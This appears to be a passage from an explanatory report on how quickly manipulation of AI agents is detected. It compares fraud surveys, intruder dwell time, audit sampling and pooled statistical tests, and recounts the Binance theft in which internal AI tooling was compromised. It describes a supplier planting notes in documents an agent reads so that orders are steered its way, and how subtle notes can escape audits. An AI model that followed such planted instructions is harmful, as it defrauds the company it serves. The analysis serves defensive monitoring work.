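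Organisations that proactively monitored or analysed their data had a median duration of 9 months, compared with 16 months for those that did not. This is a correlation, and other figures in the survey suggest that monitoring explains only part of it:

- Organisations with at least 100 employees were much more likely to monitor their data than smaller ones (58% against 17%), and they were also more likely to have every other control in the survey.
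- A code of conduct had a similar association with shorter frauds, at 12 months against 18, although a code of conduct does not search for anything.
- About half of the organisations monitored their data, but automated monitoring was the initial means of detection in only about 3% of cases. Tips exposed 43%.

Data analysis may have helped in other ways, since internal auditors use it too and they uncovered 15% of the frauds. The survey leaves out frauds that nobody discovered. If monitoring exposes old frauds that would otherwise have stayed hidden, those cases lengthen the median duration for monitored organisations, so the seven-month difference understates the benefit.

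It is unclear whether a manipulated agent would escape notice for longer than a dishonest employee. In ACFE's survey, employees supplied 55% of the tips, and 84% of the fraudsters had shown at least one behavioural warning sign. Colleagues would have fewer such signs to notice in an agent whose instructions and manner had not changed. But an agent can leave a complete record of every purchase, and a supplier that keeps losing contracts may still complain (vendors supplied 11% of the tips in the survey).

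### Intruders and delayed results

Security companies measure dwell time, the number of days an intruder spends in a network before someone detects them. It corresponds to the first two intervals combined, because the count starts when the intruder gets in, even if the harm comes later. *M-Trends 2026* (2026), from Google's incident-response business Mandiant, reports a global median of 14 days across Mandiant's 2025 investigations, up from 11 the year before.

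The 14-day median combines very different attackers. Some criminal groups aim for immediate impact and are soon detected because of the damage, while espionage groups and malicious insiders try to stay hidden as long as possible. A supplier that wants a few extra orders each month is more like the second group, so its manipulation would probably go unnoticed for longer than 14 days. The supplier also doesn't need to enter the network if the agent reads its website.

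Mandiant links the increase to intruders who hide in edge devices, which sit at the boundary of a network and often lack standard logging. Manipulation of an agent's memory can similarly go unnoticed if the system does not log the entries it retrieves.

Some monitors also add a processing delay, such as Salesforce's system, whose results arrive 12 to 24 hours after a session. This delay is the minimum time between an attack's first effect and an alert. An extra day adds only about 2% to the seven weeks of purchases needed to reveal a change in Northline's share, but an alert about a theft completed in an afternoon would come too late to stop it.

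### What an audit would catch

A company without a monitor might rely on auditors who read a random sample of decisions. Suppose they read 2% of the agent's decisions and recognise one manipulated decision in ten when they see it. Both percentages are invented. The chance that the auditors discover any particular manipulated decision is then

0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002

If these chances are independent, the probability that the auditors have made a discovery after n manipulated decisions is

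1 − (1 − 0.002)ⁿ

The average number of manipulated decisions up to the first discovery is 1 / 0.002, or 500. The median is 347, where the probability of discovery first reaches one half. The average is higher because some companies would go much longer without a discovery. One in ten would still have found nothing after 1,150 manipulated decisions.

In the Northline example, 34 awards a quarter, or about 2.6 a week, went to Northline after the agent used the planted note. At that rate, the audit would take 191 weeks on average, with a median of 133. The statistical test that pooled all the agent's awards needed about seven weeks to have a roughly even chance of raising an alert. The median is therefore the fairer comparison, and by that measure the audit takes about 19 times as long.

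The audit is slow because the auditors read only 12 of the 600 awards in a quarter, and on average fewer than one of those 12 is manipulated. If each manipulated award cost the company an extra $600, as the toner order did, the company would lose about $11,000 in seven weeks and $208,000 by the audit's median detection time.

The result depends heavily on the two invented percentages:

| Decisions read | Manipulated decisions recognised | Manipulated decisions per quarter | Average time | Median time |
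|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 34 | 191 weeks | 133 weeks |
| 2% | 1% | 34 | 1,912 weeks | 1,325 weeks |
| 2% | 50% | 34 | 38 weeks | 26 weeks |
| 10% | 10% | 34 | 38 weeks | 26 weeks |
| 100% | 10% | 34 | 3.8 weeks | 2.7 weeks |
| 2% | 10% | 340 | 19 weeks | 13 weeks |

The last row represents a company that buys ten times as much. Its pooled test would also be ten times as fast, so the comparison between the two methods would not change.

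Reading every decision would detect manipulation sooner than the pooled test, even if auditors recognised only one manipulated award in ten. At that rate, an audit would need to cover about 37% of decisions to match the pooled test's seven weeks. People could hardly read that many. A language model could, but false alarms would then be a problem. If it wrongly flagged 6% of legitimate awards, the company would get about 34 false alarms a quarter, along with three or four correct alarms.

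The assumption of independence may be even more important than the percentages. Suppose that one planted note in ten is clumsy and auditors recognise every decision it caused, but they recognise none of the decisions caused by the other nine. The average recognition rate is still 10%, but auditors would find the clumsy notes after 19 weeks on average and would never find the others. This is a realistic concern because a note that produces one plausible order will probably produce plausible orders every time.

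The seven-week estimate is also optimistic because it assumes the company tests only one supplier. If the company tested 200 suppliers and corrected for the number of tests, it would need about nine weeks for an even chance of an alert. If it also corrected for repeating the tests every week for a quarter, it would need about 13 weeks. The second correction is stricter than necessary because each week's running total overlaps heavily with the previous one.

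The pooled test's relative advantage shrinks as manipulation gets weaker, because halving the number of manipulated awards doubles the audit's detection time but quadruples the pooled test's. If Northline's share rose only from 10% to 12%, or by 12 awards a quarter, the pooled test would take about 44 weeks and the audit an average of 542 weeks. The audit would be faster only if the share rose by less than about 0.16 percentage points, and both methods would then take more than a century.

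An auditor who recognises a manipulated order has found specific evidence and may be close to confirming the cause. The pooled test only raises an alert about a supplier, so someone still has to find the note.

### The Binance theft

The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October 2026 is one of the few real attacks involving a company's own AI tool for which dates are available. It affected about $6.34 billion in digital assets, according to initial findings that Binance (2026) published on 3 November. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied responsibility.

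The attackers prepared for about five months. In June, an engineer who worked on Binance's wallets searched online for a popular AI coding tool and downloaded a tampered version of Homebrew, a program for installing software. Binance's security team noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials. By then the attackers had learned what the engineer's job was and who his colleagues were.

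In September, a supposed project director contacted a second engineer through a recruitment platform. Constantin (2026) recounts in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* that the engineer went through several interviews, including a video call with the supposed chief executive. The fake employer then asked him to download a coding test containing malware.

On 20 October, the attackers used this engineer's computer and Binance's internal AI tool to take control of two wallet engineers' systems. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to reach the service that authorises transfers from Binance's wallets.

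It is unclear how the attackers used the tool. Binance lists "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' techniques, which could mean that they planted instructions for the tool to follow or that they used it through a stolen account. Only the first would be manipulation of an agent. Chowdhary (2026), in *How Binance, Tether and Circle froze $2.3 billion in an hour*, points out that Binance's investigation does not establish that an AI model planned or carried out the theft on its own.

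The theft exposed the attack. The first alert Binance describes from that evening was about large transfers, and it came after wallets on three networks had sent funds to the attackers. The table combines times from Binance and Chowdhary, converted to UTC.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 20:05 to 20:09 | Five wallets send 233.46 million XRP, a cryptocurrency, to the attackers |
| 20:38 | Taylor Monahan, an outside security researcher, contacts Tether, which issues a digital currency pegged to the dollar |
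| 21:15 | Binance publicly acknowledges a potential security issue |
| 23:56 | The last unauthorised transfer goes through |
| 00:10 | Binance cancels the permission that the attackers had given themselves over one of its wallets |

Binance does not give the exact time of its internal alert, but it must have known of a problem by 21:15, so the alert came at most 70 minutes after the first theft. If the takeover of the two engineers' systems on 20 October counts as the first effect, the interval was nine days. Constantin and Chowdhary mention no alert about the AI tool during those nine days.

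These two ways of counting lead to different conclusions about monitoring. A system that delivers results after 12 to 24 hours would have reported the transfers only after the last one had gone through. It would have had more than a week to flag the misuse of the AI tool, if the tool had behaved unusually and its logs had recorded this.

Another 18,270 bitcoin left after the alert, according to the order of events in Binance's findings. Suspending withdrawals did not protect one of the wallets, because the attackers had used an Ethereum feature to give their own program permission to move the wallet's funds. That permission was stored on the blockchain, outside Binance's systems, so it remained valid when Binance shut down its services. Cancelling it required a special procedure because no single key controlled the wallet.

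Finding the cause took longer. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published on 30 October, suggested the cause might be a single engineer's laptop. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that the company then found "additional points of breach". Richard Teng, Binance's chief executive, said the attackers had used a self-destruct mechanism to erase their tools and traces as they went.

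Binance described the AI tool's role on 3 November, 14 days after the attackers had used the tool and five days after the theft. By then, Binance had rebuilt or replaced the affected systems and expanded its use of AI to detect unusual behaviour. About $2.85 billion, or 45% of the affected assets, had been frozen or intercepted. The investigation was still open, so the account of the tool may change.

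A theft of this size becomes obvious within minutes, so it is a poor guide to quiet manipulation. If the attackers had used their access to skew small decisions, they would have made no large transfers to trigger the alert.

### From alert to repair

A company can often limit the damage before it confirms the cause. Binance suspended withdrawals before it knew how the attackers had got in. A purchasing team could stop its agent from using a suspicious note, or require a person to approve orders from one supplier. But restrictions prompted by false alerts would interrupt legitimate business. If 14% of alerts are real, as in the earlier TraceAegis calculation, that would happen with about six in seven restrictions.

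Without such restrictions, the manipulation continues until someone investigates the alert. Suppose a monitor raises 50 alerts a week and the staff can resolve 40. After six months, the backlog is 260 alerts, and staff who take them in order reach a new one after six and a half weeks. Added to the seven weeks the pooled test needed to raise the alert, that makes 13 and a half weeks. A more sensitive monitor would raise the alert sooner but lengthen the queue, so the total time could increase.

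Deleting the planted note may not end its effect, because the agent's memory may still hold copies and the company may still have standing orders that the agent placed because of the note. Similarly, the attackers' permission at Binance outlasted the shutdown of the service they had used to create it.

The company can check a repair by watching later purchases of the same kind. In the Northline example, the agent used the note for about three awards a week, and Northline won 85% of them. The check therefore takes about two weeks, long enough for six more awards. If Northline wins no more than one of those six, the repair has very probably worked. That result would occur only about once in 2,500 times if the 85% rate had continued, but 89% of the time at Northline's normal 10% share.

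Even after a successful repair, the same outsider can try again. Binance dealt with the infected computer in June, but the attackers kept what they had learned from it and approached another engineer in September. If a company deletes a supplier's note, the supplier still knows at least that the agent reads its documents, and it can write a less obvious note next time.
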